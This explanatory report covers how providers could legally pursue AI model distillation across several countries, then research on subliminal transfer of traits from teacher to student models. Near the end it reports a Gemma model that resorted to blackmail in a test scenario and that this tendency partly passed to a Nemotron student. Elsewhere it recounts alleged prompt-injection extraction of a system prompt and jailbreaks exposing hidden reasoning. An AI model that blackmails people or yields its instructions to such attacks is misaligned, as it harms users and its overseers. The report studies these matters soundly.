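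The law defines a business without regard to nationality, but an American provider would find it harder to show the required harm to its interests and to market competition. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so it could point to few lost sales there. It might rely on lost sales elsewhere, although a Chinese court may not treat those as harm to competition in China. The revised law applies to conduct abroad only if that conduct disrupts China's market and harms businesses or consumers in China. That provision would be more useful to a Chinese provider whose model an American company had distilled.

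Regulators can fine a company that violates the data clause between 100,000 and 1 million yuan, or up to 5 million in serious cases. Damages depend on the claimant's loss or the infringer's profit. When neither can be determined, Feng and colleagues say, a court may award up to 5 million yuan. The article on damages sets that limit only for trade secrets and for confusing imitation of names and brands, but a 2022 interpretation by the Supreme People's Court extended it to online unfair competition under the earlier law. For a lab that spends hundreds of millions on a model, 5 million yuan (about $700,000) is a minor cost, so an order to stop the violation would matter more.

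### The Douyin ruling

Before the revision, Chinese courts protected data and AI models mainly under Article 2 of the same law, which requires businesses to act in good faith and follow business ethics. In one case, a company had offered for download 200 hours of another company's 1,505-hour set of Mandarin speech recordings, made for training speech software. The courts found that the set was not an original compilation, and that it was not a trade secret because its owner had published those 200 hours itself under an open license. They still held that the copying was unfair competition because it broke the license's terms, and awarded 100,000 yuan plus costs. The Beijing High People's Court describes the case in a casebook on technology law from the city's authorities.

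The speech case shows that Chinese law can protect a collection that is neither original nor secret. But the owner of that collection had paid speakers, recorded them and assembled the recordings, whereas a provider that answers questions one by one has not assembled its answers into a collection.

The best-known ruling on an AI model concerns a feature of Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, that turns people in photos and videos into comic characters. Douyin's owner launched the feature in June 2020, after training a model on pictures of real people paired with comic characters drawn by artists. In August 2020 the company Yiruike added a similar effect to its B612 camera app. Douyin's owner sued Yiruike for copyright infringement and unfair competition.

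The trial court compared the two models with the help of technical experts. The models' images were similar in style, details and even flaws. The models also matched closely inside, including in their structure and the data of their convolutional layers, which detect visual patterns. Yiruike said that another company had developed its model independently, but could not produce adequate records of the development or training.

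The court awarded 1.5 million yuan plus 100,000 for costs. On March 31, 2025, the Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld the decision. It held that the model's structure and parameters, meaning its weights, were a legally protected competitive interest because Douyin had invested heavily in them and gained an advantage from them. China IP Law Update's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* stresses that the protection came from Article 2, not copyright.

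In a black-box distillation case, the comparison of the models' internals would probably favor the distiller, because the student model has its own weights. The ruling clearly covers copying a model file, but extending it to copying only a model's behavior would be a large step.

Two parts of the court's reasoning could still help a provider. The court treated investment and the resulting advantage as worth protecting in themselves, and a provider can show both. It also expected Yiruike to prove independent development once access and similarity pointed to copying. A rule that makes the distiller produce its training records would be very valuable to a provider. But chatbots can resemble each other even when neither was copied, so a court might want stronger evidence of copying before shifting the burden of proof.

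The Beijing High People's Court warns against reading too much into the case. It says unfair competition law isn't a universal means of protecting new technology, and that similarity should be legal when it results from public research, lawful improvement or substantially different functions. Chinese courts are still working out the rules. In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court published nine more model cases on unfair competition, some of them about AI-generated content and ways around platform rules, according to MLex's *China courts clarify unfair-competition risks for AI, digital conduct* (2026).

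### Hot news in the United States

The United States has no database right. Between 1996 and 2004, Congress considered several bills to create one but passed none. The closest American equivalent is the "hot news" claim, which comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *International News Service v. Associated Press* (1918). During the First World War, International News Service took Associated Press stories from bulletin boards and early newspaper editions on the East Coast and sent them to its own customers, some of whom could print them as early as AP's customers did. The Court held that this was unfair competition even though nobody owned the facts.

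Little of that rule survives. It now exists only in some states' law, and federal copyright law displaces, or "preempts", most state claims that amount to copyright under another name. In *NBA v. Motorola* (1997), the federal appeals court in New York described the narrow claim that remains. The plaintiff must gather or generate time-sensitive information at a cost. The defendant must be free-riding on that effort and competing directly with the plaintiff, and such free-riding must threaten the existence or quality of the plaintiff's product. The basketball league lost because Motorola and its partner had paid their own people to collect the scores they sent to pagers.

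A provider could easily prove cost and direct competition. It could probably prove free-riding too, since the rival, unlike Motorola, took the answers from the provider itself. But most of the answers aren't time-sensitive. The solution to a mathematics problem is as useful for training next month as it is today. The test requires the information itself to be time-sensitive, so it wouldn't be enough for a provider to show that its lead over competitors loses value with time. It would also be hard to prove that distillation threatens the product's existence while providers keep investing in new models.

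The same court narrowed the claim again in *Barclays Capital v. Theflyonthewall.com* (2011). A website had published investment banks' stock recommendations before the banks' clients could act on them. The court held that copyright law preempted the banks' claim, partly because the banks had created the recommendations rather than gathered them as news. The horse-racing ruling made a similar distinction, and both rulings are a problem for a model provider because it creates its outputs rather than gathering them.

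Preemption applies only to material within the subject matter of copyright, so a provider could try to avoid it by arguing that text without a human author falls outside that subject matter. The argument is untested, and courts may well reject it, since they have usually applied preemption to uncopyrightable facts inside ordinary works. If they accepted it, the provider would still need a state whose law recognized its claim and would have to show that the answers were time-sensitive.

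### The example in each jurisdiction

In the table, the objects and tests come from statutes and rulings. The likely results for the 16 million answers are inferences.

| Jurisdiction | Object protected | Test | Likely result | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | contents of a database, for 15 years | substantial investment in obtaining, verifying or presenting; extraction of a substantial part; risk to that investment; EU maker | claim fails, and a US provider can't own the right | whether some answers count as obtained rather than created |
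| UK | as in the EU | as in the EU, but with a UK maker and no duty to follow *CV-Online* | claim fails, and a US provider can't own the right | how far British courts will follow the EU's test of harm |
| Japan | electronic data provided to particular people | significant accumulation; wrongful acquisition or use | claim probably fails | whether answers generated one at a time are accumulated data |
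| South Korea | similar data; also results of substantial investment | wrongful acquisition; for results, use contrary to fair commercial practice | data claim probably fails; broader claim is arguable | whether answers without copyright are in the public domain |
| China | data that a business lawfully holds; also competitive interests such as a model's weights | improper means, harm to the business and to competition; for other interests, breach of business ethics | arguable, with strong evidence on improper means | whether the provider holds the answers, and whether a company with no Chinese sales suffers relevant harm |
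| United States | time-sensitive information, in some states | cost, free-riding, direct competition and a threat to the product | claim very probably fails | whether preemption applies to text without a human author |

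## Claims from contract, trade secrets and computer access

A provider that owns neither its model's answers nor any collection of them can still sue a distiller for getting them through breach of contract, misappropriation of trade secrets or unauthorized computer access. The 2026 allegations of false accounts fit these claims better than they fit copyright. But a distiller that bought its data from someone else may avoid all three claims.

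### The customer's promise

The main providers forbid customers to use outputs to build competing models. OpenAI's terms of March 2023 banned using output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI". OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and SpaceXAI all had such a condition in 2026, according to Legal Layer's *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?*. A customer who trains a small model to sort its own invoices probably doesn't break OpenAI's clause, since that model doesn't compete with OpenAI. Microsoft's stricter 2024 terms banned using data from its AI services to train any other AI service. Meta banned using Llama 2's outputs to improve other models, but dropped the ban for Llama 3.1 and instead required derived models to have "Llama" in their names.

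Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, collected these clauses and concluded that many of them may be unenforceable. They don't think contract formation is the main difficulty. Most US courts hold customers to terms they had reasonable notice of, and a conspicuous link is usually enough. In 2024 Anthropic required people to accept its terms before opening a Claude account, while OpenAI offered a version of ChatGPT that needed no login. This difference could matter, because in January 2024 a California court rejected Meta's contract claim against Bright Data, which had collected public Facebook and Instagram pages without logging in.

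A person who signs up under a false name is usually still bound by the contract, because they agreed to it by clicking. But if a reseller opened the account, the contract binds the reseller, and it binds the lab behind the reseller only if the provider can prove that the reseller acted as the lab's agent.

A provider can use its logs to prove some breaches, such as a customer's use of a false identity. A breach of the clause on competing models is harder to prove, because the provider can't see what a customer trains. OpenAI's 2023 terms also banned automated extraction of outputs, except as permitted through its API, which a large-scale distiller would probably use.

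Damages are another problem. They should put the provider where it would have been if the customer had kept its promise. The customer paid for the answers, so the provider's loss is the business the student model took from it. The provider would have to show which sales it lost and how much of the student's ability came from the teacher. A contract can fix the damages in advance, but US courts enforce the agreed sum only if it isn't a penalty. An order to stop selling the student model would be worth more to a provider, but courts grant such orders only when money isn't an adequate remedy.

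A suit over website terms can succeed, as LinkedIn's case against hiQ Labs shows. hiQ used software to copy LinkedIn profiles and sold analyses of them. In 2022 a federal court in California held that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's terms, partly through contractors who used fake profiles, but left some of hiQ's defenses for trial. The parties then agreed to a judgment of $500,000, which would hardly deter a large AI lab. As of 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no AI developer that had done more than suspend accounts to enforce its terms.

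Collecting money from a lab abroad would be harder still. The lawyer Sarah Tishler, in Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*, says it would be "very challenging" to address conduct outside the United States through an American court. A US judgment is useful if the distiller has customers, money or cloud accounts in the country. Otherwise the provider must ask a foreign court to recognize it, and China has no treaty with the United States that requires its courts to do so. Enforcement would be easier if the terms call for arbitration, because both countries have joined the New York Convention on enforcing arbitration awards.

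### Whether copyright law overrides the promise

Henderson and Lemley's main argument is that a provider with no copyright in an answer shouldn't be able to create an equivalent right by contract. Contract claims arise under state law, so they face the same preemption rule as hot news claims. In most courts, a state claim survives if it requires an extra element that makes it different in kind from a claim for copying. Courts disagree about whether a promise makes a claim different enough.

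The leading case for enforcing such promises is *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996). ProCD sold telephone listings on CD-ROM, at a lower price to buyers who agreed not to use them commercially. Matthew Zeidenberg bought the cheaper version and sold access to the listings online. The federal appeals court in Chicago enforced the license even though it assumed that copyright did not protect the listings. It reasoned that a contract, unlike copyright, restricts only the people who make it.

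The New York appeals court took the opposite view in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius runs a website where fans transcribe song lyrics. It accused Google of copying its transcriptions through an intermediary and showing them in search results, which drew visitors away from its site. Genius had hidden a pattern of curly and straight apostrophes in some lyrics to prove the copying. Songwriters and publishers owned the copyright in the lyrics, so Genius sued for breach of its terms of service instead of infringement. The court held that the Copyright Act preempted the claim because Genius was trying to control reproduction, which copyright law governs.

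Henderson and Lemley call the Genius case almost exactly the same scenario as distillation. In both, a company uses website terms to control what others do with text it doesn't own. The decision is weaker support than it looks because it was a summary order, which doesn't bind later courts. The restrictions also differ, because Genius's claim was about copying, while a clause against building a competing model forbids something that copyright owners can't forbid. A novelist, for example, can't stop readers from writing rival novels. A provider could therefore argue that its clause isn't equivalent to copyright.

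That argument would help with preemption but would also make the clause look like a simple agreement not to compete. Henderson and Lemley expect courts to be warier of such conditions than of an outright refusal to sell. In 2024 a California court let antitrust claims proceed against LinkedIn, which had allegedly given better access to its data to companies that promised not to compete with it. California law doesn't automatically forbid restraints between businesses, but a court may weigh whether a restraint harms competition more than it helps.

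Preemption can also apply when a state-law claim, though not equivalent to copyright, would obstruct the purposes of federal law. Judge William Alsup relied on this in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024). Bright Data had scraped public posts from X, formerly Twitter, and sold the data. X's users own their posts, and X has only a non-exclusive license to them. Alsup dismissed X's claims over the scraping and sale, writing that X would "entrench its own private copyright system". He gave three reasons:

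- X sought a right to exclude others that its users had never given it.
- Its terms would deprive scrapers of fair use.
- It would take material that Congress had left free, such as user names and counts of likes, out of the public domain.

All three of the court's reasons in *X Corp.* have some force against an AI provider. The provider gives customers whatever rights it has in the answers. Its claims would deny distillers the fair use argument that it makes for its own training, and would let it control text that nobody owns. But unlike public posts, a model's answers exist only because the provider generates them for a customer, who has usually accepted its terms. *X Corp.* is also a trial court's decision, which other judges may decline to follow.

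Alsup distinguished X's mass-market terms from a contract that two sophisticated businesses negotiate, so a provider's individually negotiated contracts with large customers should be safer than its standard terms. Negotiated contracts can still be unclear. Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* describes a dispute in which the legal publisher Fastcase sued Alexi, an AI company that had licensed Fastcase's data, for going beyond the license. Alexi replied that the agreement was never meant to keep the data out of its generative AI product.

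The result may depend on where a provider sues. Henderson and Lemley count the federal appeals courts that cover New York and Ohio among those that reject *ProCD*, and "perhaps" the one that covers California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. They also cite an earlier survey that counted the California court among those that follow *ProCD*. They think courts are more likely to enforce terms against harmful uses, such as disinformation, than terms against competition, because the former protect interests outside copyright. A provider may therefore find it easier to enforce a ban on using its model for fraud than a ban on distilling it.

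### Ryanair v. PR Aviation

EU law treats the same situation in almost the opposite way. PR Aviation ran a website that compared flight prices and took some of its data from Ryanair's website. Visitors had to tick a box accepting terms that banned automated extraction for commercial purposes before they could see that data. A Dutch appeal court found that Ryanair had no database right in its flight data, and the Dutch Supreme Court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the airline could still rely on its terms.

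In 2015 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the Database Directive limits contract terms only for databases that it protects. The owner of an unprotected database can therefore restrict its use by contract, subject to national law. An American provider can't own the EU database right, so it may have more freedom to set contract terms in Amsterdam than in New York.

A distiller in Europe might instead invoke the EU's Software Directive, which lets someone with the right to use a copy of a program study how it works, even if the contract forbids it. But a customer who sends prompts to Claude has no copy of the model. The rule is more likely to help someone who downloads a model, if a court accepts that a model is a program.

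A provider's terms do not normally bind someone who never accepted them, in either Europe or the United States. *Ryanair* does not remove this weakness of contract claims, because PR Aviation had itself accepted Ryanair's terms by ticking a box.

### People who only receive the outputs

If a customer posts a million of ChatGPT's answers online and a lab that has never used ChatGPT trains on them, the customer may have broken OpenAI's terms, but the lab never agreed to those terms. Henderson and Lemley write that "IP rights operate against the world, but contracts don't." Courts have sometimes enforced restrictions against later owners of a physical object or a copy of a program, but OpenAI attaches no contract to the text its model returns and disclaims ownership of it.

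Henderson and Lemley note that providers generally let customers share outputs, so even a customer who runs queries for someone else might not break the terms. A provider could partly fix this by forbidding customers to supply outputs to competitors for training, but it could then sue only the customers, who may have little money.

A lab that pays customers to break such a term faces more legal risk. Most US states let a company sue an outsider who knowingly induces someone to break a contract with it. This is also a state-law claim, and X Corp. brought a version of it against Bright Data. A court that considers the contract term preempted would probably also reject the claim against the outsider.

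### What is secret in an answer anyone can buy

Trade secret law can apply to people who never agreed to a contract. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act protects information that is valuable because others don't know it and can't readily discover it by proper means, if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. A person is liable for acquiring the information by improper means, or for using it while knowing, or having reason to know, that someone else acquired it that way. Improper means include misrepresentation, electronic espionage and breach of a duty to maintain secrecy, but not reverse engineering.

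False accounts look a lot like misrepresentation, so a provider's main difficulty in a trade secret claim is identifying the secret. The model's answers don't easily qualify because, as Sokhansanj points out, anyone with an account can get them, and a customer may publish them.

A more ambitious theory treats everything the model has learned as the secret. Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* quotes an analysis describing this secret as an "aggregate of learned representations" that the owner makes available only through controlled access. A provider's weights are a good candidate for a trade secret, but a black-box distiller never gets them. It learns how the model behaves, and learning from a product's behavior is ordinary reverse engineering.

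Legal Layer argues that a distiller loses the right to reverse-engineer when it knowingly breaks a term against distillation. On this view, the right belongs to someone who buys a product outright, while a model's customer gets only conditional access. The post relies on *ProCD* and on *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), in which a court enforced a contractual ban on reverse engineering. Those cases support liability for breach of contract, but neither court treated the breach as theft of a trade secret. Legal Layer concedes that nobody has tested this extension to distillation.

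The lawyer Michael Ng argues in Kobre & Kim's *Michael Ng featured in IAM Magazine on AI Distillation* that wide access need not destroy secrecy if customers get the information under clear contractual safeguards, such as a ban on distillation. That could work for information customers must keep confidential. But a ban on training a rival model doesn't require customers to keep answers secret. A customer could print Claude's answer in a newspaper without breaking the ban.

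According to *Trade Secrets 2026* (Gershenson and Pope, 2026), companies suing over AI have compared models to ordinary software, whose source code can remain secret after the program goes on sale. The comparison supports protecting a model's weights, which customers don't see either. It doesn't help against a distiller who learns only from what the model does, since rivals are also allowed to learn from what a program does.

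### Compulife v. Newman

*Compulife v. Newman* is the best precedent for treating many public answers as one secret. Compulife maintains a database of life insurance premiums and offers free quotes from it on a public website. A competitor used a bot to request tens of millions of quotes, covering every combination of customer details in two ZIP codes. In 2020 the federal appeals court in Atlanta held that the whole collection could be a trade secret even if no single quote was, because a person couldn't realistically gather so much by hand. It also held that taking the data with a bot could be improper. Legal Layer recounts that the court drew on a 1970 case about photographers who flew over an unfinished chemical plant to see a secret process. A lower court later found the competitor liable for the scraping, and the appeals court affirmed in 2024.

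A provider could make the same argument about 16 million answers, which no ordinary customer would collect. But the bot in *Compulife* copied part of an existing database, record by record, while a language model has no stored table of answers for a distiller to reconstruct. The bot also had a finite list of ZIP codes to work through, whereas even 16 million exchanges cover a tiny part of what someone could ask a chatbot. *Compulife* therefore helps a provider show that the scale of collection can be improper, but not that the collected answers are its trade secret.

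### Hidden prompts and hidden reasoning

A provider has a better claim to what it withholds from paying customers. OpenEvidence, whose AI answers doctors' questions, sued its Canadian competitor Pathway Medical over such material in February 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025) reports that Pathway allegedly impersonated a medical provider to get around a limit on non-medical use. It then allegedly used dozens of prompt injections, inputs that trick a model into disobeying its instructions, to make the system reveal how it worked. The targets included the system prompt, which holds the model's standing instructions. OpenEvidence alleged trade secret theft, computer fraud, circumvention of technical protection, breach of contract and unfair competition.

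Patently-O expected OpenEvidence's trade-secrets suit against Pathway to test whether extracting data from a generative AI system is lawful reverse engineering (*OpenEvidence v. Pathway*, 2025). Pathway asked the court to dismiss the case as speculation meant to thwart competition (Law360, *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Pathway Medical, Inc. et al*, 2025). After Doximity bought Pathway, OpenEvidence dropped the suit in October 2025, before any ruling on the merits, and planned to pursue its allegations in a separate case against Doximity (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition*, 2025). OpenEvidence settled a similar suit against Veracity Health that autumn, and the Doximity case settled in October 2026 (Hughes, *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*, 2026).

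A win for OpenEvidence would have only slightly helped providers whose models had been distilled. A system prompt is a fixed text that a company's staff usually write and keep from customers, whereas a model's ordinary answers vary and customers see them.

Rivals value hidden reasoning traces, and a provider that encrypts them or shows customers only summaries has taken measures to keep them secret. Sokhansanj accepted that the trade secret argument would be different if distillers obtained full nonpublic reasoning, as OpenAI now alleges some did. If OpenAI is right, these traces are probably the strongest basis for a trade secret claim against a distiller.

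A defendant could still object that it only typed prompts into a service it had paid for, and that anything the model will write on request is readily discoverable. Gershenson and Pope raise this as a general problem for AI secrets. Outside researchers found a similar weakness in OpenAI's models, which somewhat supports the objection. But a secret that takes skill and deception to extract isn't necessarily easy to discover. A court would also have to decide whether the secret is the individual traces, many of which deal with a customer's own mathematics problem, or the way of reasoning that thousands of them reveal together.

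Someone who receives traces from others is harder to hold liable, because the provider has to prove what the recipient knew. In June 2026 a California judge dismissed a trade secret suit by xAI against OpenAI, which had hired some of xAI's former employees. xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from them, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*. A lab that downloads a public dataset of mixed and edited transcripts would have a strong defense that it did not knowingly obtain confidential information.

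### Van Buren and closed gates

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, forbids obtaining information from a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorized access. A violation can be a crime, and the victim can also sue. Companies once used the Act against people who merely broke a website's rules, but the Supreme Court largely ended that in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021).

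Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, searched a license plate database in return for money. His job gave him access to the database, but his department's rules forbade private searches. The Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that he had not violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). A person who may obtain information for some purposes doesn't violate the Act by obtaining it for another, as the Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) explains. The Court compared access to a gate that is either open or closed to a user. The CFAA therefore doesn't cover a customer who buys ordinary answers and trains a rival model on them, even if the provider forbids it.

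The Court didn't decide whether a gate must be a technical barrier or can also be a contract. The appeals court in New York avoided the same question in *United States v. Cuomo*. Guy Cuomo helped run a business that found out where debtors worked and sold the information for about $90 a person. His staff opened accounts on New York State's website in debtors' names and began applications for unemployment benefits, because the system then displayed the applicant's latest employer. They used private networks to hide their location after states blocked their office's internet address. Cuomo was sentenced to 45 months in prison, including a mandatory two years for identity theft.

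In *USA v. Cuomo* (2025), the Second Circuit held that Cuomo had reached debtors' employment records on a website by getting past a technical gate without authorization. Anyone could open an account on the site, as Cuomo argued, but to see employment records users also had to prove their identity by entering a Social Security number and address.

The case is of limited help to a provider. Cuomo used real people's identities to see records meant only for them, whereas a distiller who signs up under an invented name usually gets the same service as every other customer. If a provider requires only an email address and a payment card, its sign-up page is more like the part of New York's website that was open to anyone. If the provider checks identity documents or company registrations, a distiller who submits false ones is closer to Cuomo.

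### Returning after a ban

A distiller that returns after the provider has banned it is more likely to be liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) than one that only breaches the terms of service. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a company logged in to Facebook with its users' permission to gather their data in one place. Facebook sent the company a cease-and-desist letter and blocked its IP addresses, but the company switched addresses and continued. The Ninth Circuit held that breaching the terms alone wouldn't violate the CFAA, but that continuing after Facebook had expressly withdrawn permission did.

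Sokhansanj considers the CFAA a more promising route against mass distillation than trade secret law, citing the use of false accounts or proxies (services that hide a user's location) to evade cutoffs. *Power Ventures* supports this view, although it predates *Van Buren*. A distiller would argue that the sign-up page was open to everyone and that it passed the same checks as any new customer. The provider has the better argument because it had cut off this customer, who regained access only by pretending to be someone else.

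The provider would have to show that the ban applied to the distiller. Closing an anonymous account does little to establish who is barred from opening another, and if a reseller held the account, the lab using it may not know it was closed. A letter telling the lab that it is banned would make it clear that the ban applied. It is uncertain whether a general rule against customers from a certain country would have the same effect as an individual ban.

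A company that sues under the CFAA usually has to show at least $5,000 in losses within a year, such as the cost of investigating the intrusion. A provider could easily reach that sum, but the Act wouldn't normally compensate it for customers lost to the student model. Prosecutors can charge people abroad but can't arrest anyone in China.

The Act applies less clearly to jailbreaks. Some researchers argue that using prompts to get past a model's refusals could count as unauthorized access, but Henderson and Lemley think it a stretch to call a cleverly worded question hacking. The claim is stronger for extracting hidden reasoning, because the customer never had permission to see it. A court would have to decide whether training a model not to reveal something creates a gate in the sense of *Van Buren*, even if a few sentences can get past it.

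Trespass, an older claim that some courts applied to scraping around 2000, is unlikely to succeed against distillers. In California it requires harm to the computer itself, and a distiller's prompts don't damage a provider's servers.

### Getting around technical protection

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, passed in 1998, forbids bypassing a technical measure, such as encryption or a password, that controls access to a copyrighted work. It also forbids selling tools made mainly for that purpose. A provider's claim against a distiller who evades account checks or extracts encrypted reasoning would normally fail at the start, because those measures guard text without a human author, which isn't a copyrighted work.

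Under section 1201, a provider could point to the copyrighted software on its servers, but the distiller receives only the software's output. The provider could also argue that refusals keep people from extracting copyrighted books that the model has memorized. Henderson and Lemley doubt that a provider would try this, because authors who sue AI companies would welcome the admission that models store their books. In 2024 the Copyright Office also took the position that bypassing a model's safeguards isn't circumvention under section 1201. The section fits a human-written system prompt better, which may be why OpenEvidence invoked the section.

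### Matching the facts to a claim

These questions take the claims in a practical order, beginning with the facts a provider can most easily establish:

1. Did the distiller, or an agent acting for it, accept terms that forbid this use? If so, the provider can sue for breach of contract.
2. Can the provider prove that the distiller trained a competing model? If it can prove only a false name or some other lesser breach, it can close the account but will struggle to show damages.
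3. Where would it sue? A court that follows *ProCD* would probably enforce the promise, one that follows *ML Genius* might not, and in the EU the lack of a database right is no obstacle.
4. Had the provider banned this distiller, and did the distiller get past a technical barrier to return? If both are true, the provider has a plausible CFAA claim.
5. Did the distiller get something that the provider hides from paying customers? If not, a trade secret claim is weak.
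6. Did the distiller bypass technical protection around a copyrighted work? Section 1201 applies only if it did.
7. If someone else collected the outputs, what did the distiller know, and did it ask for them? The answers matter for trade secrets and for inducing a breach of contract.

Suppose a California startup opens an account in its own name, buys 400,000 answers to programming questions and trains a competing assistant on them. The provider has a contract claim because the startup accepted the terms and broke them, though the claim may be preempted and damages are hard to prove. The CFAA doesn't apply because the startup had access to the service and the provider never banned it. A trade secret claim fails because the startup received nothing secret, and section 1201 doesn't apply because it didn't bypass any technical protections.

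Suppose the provider detects the startup's training, closes its account and sends it a letter withdrawing permission. The startup then opens 50 accounts under invented names, hides its location and continues. The contract claim gets stronger, because the provider can use its logs to prove the false names and the startup would struggle to plead ignorance of the terms after the letter. The provider also gains a plausible CFAA claim, at least for the period after the letter. Using false names could count as improper means under trade secret law, but the answers are no more secret than before. If the startup also made the model write out its hidden reasoning, the trade secret claim would become serious.

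A third company buys 400,000 transcripts from ordinary users who recorded their own conversations. Variant's *License to Distill* describes a similar arrangement, in which users sell their transcripts through a browser plugin. The buyer never accepted the provider's terms or accessed its computers, so it isn't liable for breach of contract and probably isn't liable under the CFAA. If the buyer had paid the users to ask questions it chose, the provider could argue that they were its agents or that it induced them to break their terms. A trade secret claim would require that the transcripts contain hidden material and that the buyer had reason to know how the users got it. If the transcripts contain only ordinary answers that users already had, the provider has no good claim against the buyer, even if the resulting model is as close a copy as the startup's.

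## Which of the teacher's traits reach the student

A student can match its teacher at programming but differ in what it refuses to do. How well a trait copies depends mainly on how often it appears in the text the distiller collects from the teacher. If a distiller collects 100,000 answers to programming and mathematics questions, and the teacher opens nine in ten with a short plan, the data contain 90,000 examples of that habit. If one prompt in 10,000 asks for something dangerous, the data contain at most ten refusals, and a filter that removes incorrect answers may remove those too.

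Style and habits of reasoning transfer easily, while traits that the teacher shows only on rare prompts, such as refusals, often don't transfer at all. But students sometimes acquire traits from text with no visible sign of them. A teacher's caution, or a flaw in it, might reach the student that way even if the distiller never sends a dangerous request.

### Subliminal learning

Alex Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 in *Subliminal Learning*. In their best-known experiment, the teacher is a language model given an instruction such as "You love owls". The researchers ask it to continue short lists of numbers and discard every reply that contains anything but numbers. They then train a student, which starts as the same model without the instruction, on the remaining lists. When asked for its favorite animal, the student often names the owl.

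*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with a small Qwen model and a teacher that preferred cats. After training on 25,800 number lists, a student named the cat 3 percent of the time when the researchers adjusted all its weights. It named the cat 87 percent of the time when they trained only a tiny adapter, a set of extra weights attached to a model that otherwise stays fixed. With 500,000 lists, adjusting all the weights also transferred the preference strongly. A weak effect in a small experiment therefore doesn't rule out a strong one in a large distillation run.

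*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) gives the best explanation so far. A model's activations are the numbers it computes internally as it reads and writes. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations in nearly the same direction whatever the topic, and a student trained on the teacher's output learns a similar shift. Undoing the shift in the student removed more than half of the acquired preference. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the shift directly to the model did not change its stated preference, and subliminal learning also failed. On this account, a trait transfers well if it affects everything the model writes in the same way, and should transfer poorly if it appears only on certain requests.

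### The theorem behind it

Cloud and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, a student moves toward its teacher whatever data it trains on. The argument has five steps:

1. The teacher and student start with identical weights. The teacher takes one small training step that improves it at some task, such as praising owls. Call the change in its weights d.
2. This step slightly changes the teacher's output on other inputs too. On any given input the change is about Jd, where J is a table of how strongly each weight affects each output.
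3. The student takes a small step to bring its own output on that input closer to the teacher's. Since it started with the same weights, the same J applies, and its weights change by a positive multiple of JᵀJd (Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped).
4. The dot product of two changes is positive if they point in broadly the same direction. For the teacher's and student's changes it is a positive multiple of |Jd|², a squared length, which can't be negative.
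5. The student therefore never moves against the teacher. Unless Jd is zero, it gets slightly better at praising owls, although it trained on something else.

A made-up model with two weights, u and v, shows how this works. Both weights start at 0. The model's owl score is u + v and its number score is u. Training the teacher on owls raises both weights to 0.1, so its owl score becomes 0.2 and its number score becomes 0.1. When a student copies only the number score, its u rises to 0.1 and its v stays at 0, so its owl score rises to 0.1, half the teacher's. A rival's model might also have u as its number score but v − u as its owl score. Copying the teacher's number score would then lower the rival's owl score to −0.1.

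The theorem covers a single small step and doesn't establish how much of the trait transfers. According to *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026), it holds only near the shared starting point, so a teacher that has moved far from that point may pass on a smaller fraction of what it learned.

*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested whether the effect lasts over many training steps. The study used a small network with ten outputs for handwritten digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to read digits. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and learned only to copy the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. It still read digits with 55 percent accuracy on average over 100 runs, against 10 percent for guessing. On 78 percent of steps, the student's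 update pointed very slightly toward better digit reading. When the researchers removed that part of each update, accuracy fell to 10 percent.

### A rival with a different base

The third step of the proof fails if the student's starting weights differ from the teacher's, because its J then differs too. Cloud and colleagues found that the number experiment worked only when the teacher and student started from the same base model.

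Later work has softened this condition. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, ran the number experiment on small research models called Pythia and OLMo. They compared each student with control students that had trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher:

| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
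| same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| one Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Traits can therefore transfer without a shared base, but such transfer is usually rare and weak. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after training so long that it harmed the student's general language ability. Transfer between model families was more reliable when students also trained on the teacher's probabilities, which a black-box distiller doesn't have.

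DeepSeek trains its own base models, so a DeepSeek student has different starting weights from Claude. It is therefore unlikely to absorb Claude's refusals, or any hidden flaws, from answers about integrals. Subliminal learning matters more to providers that distill within their own model families and to people whose student and teacher models are built on the same downloadable model.

Ordinary text can carry traits between model families in other ways. In *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, Conmy (2026) collected one model's answers to about 20,000 everyday prompts and trained a model from a different family on them. One teacher was a Google Gemma model that writes despondent replies when users keep telling it that it is wrong. A Qwen student showed a milder form of this behavior, even though Conmy had removed every answer that an automated judge flagged for negative emotion before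 training.

Conmy also tested a Gemma model that resorted to blackmail nearly every time in a fictional scenario built to tempt it. Training on the Gemma model's answers raised the blackmail rate of Nvidia's Nemotron model from about 5 to 26 percent. A Qwen base model trained the same way hardly ever blackmailed, so this kind of transfer isn't reliable.

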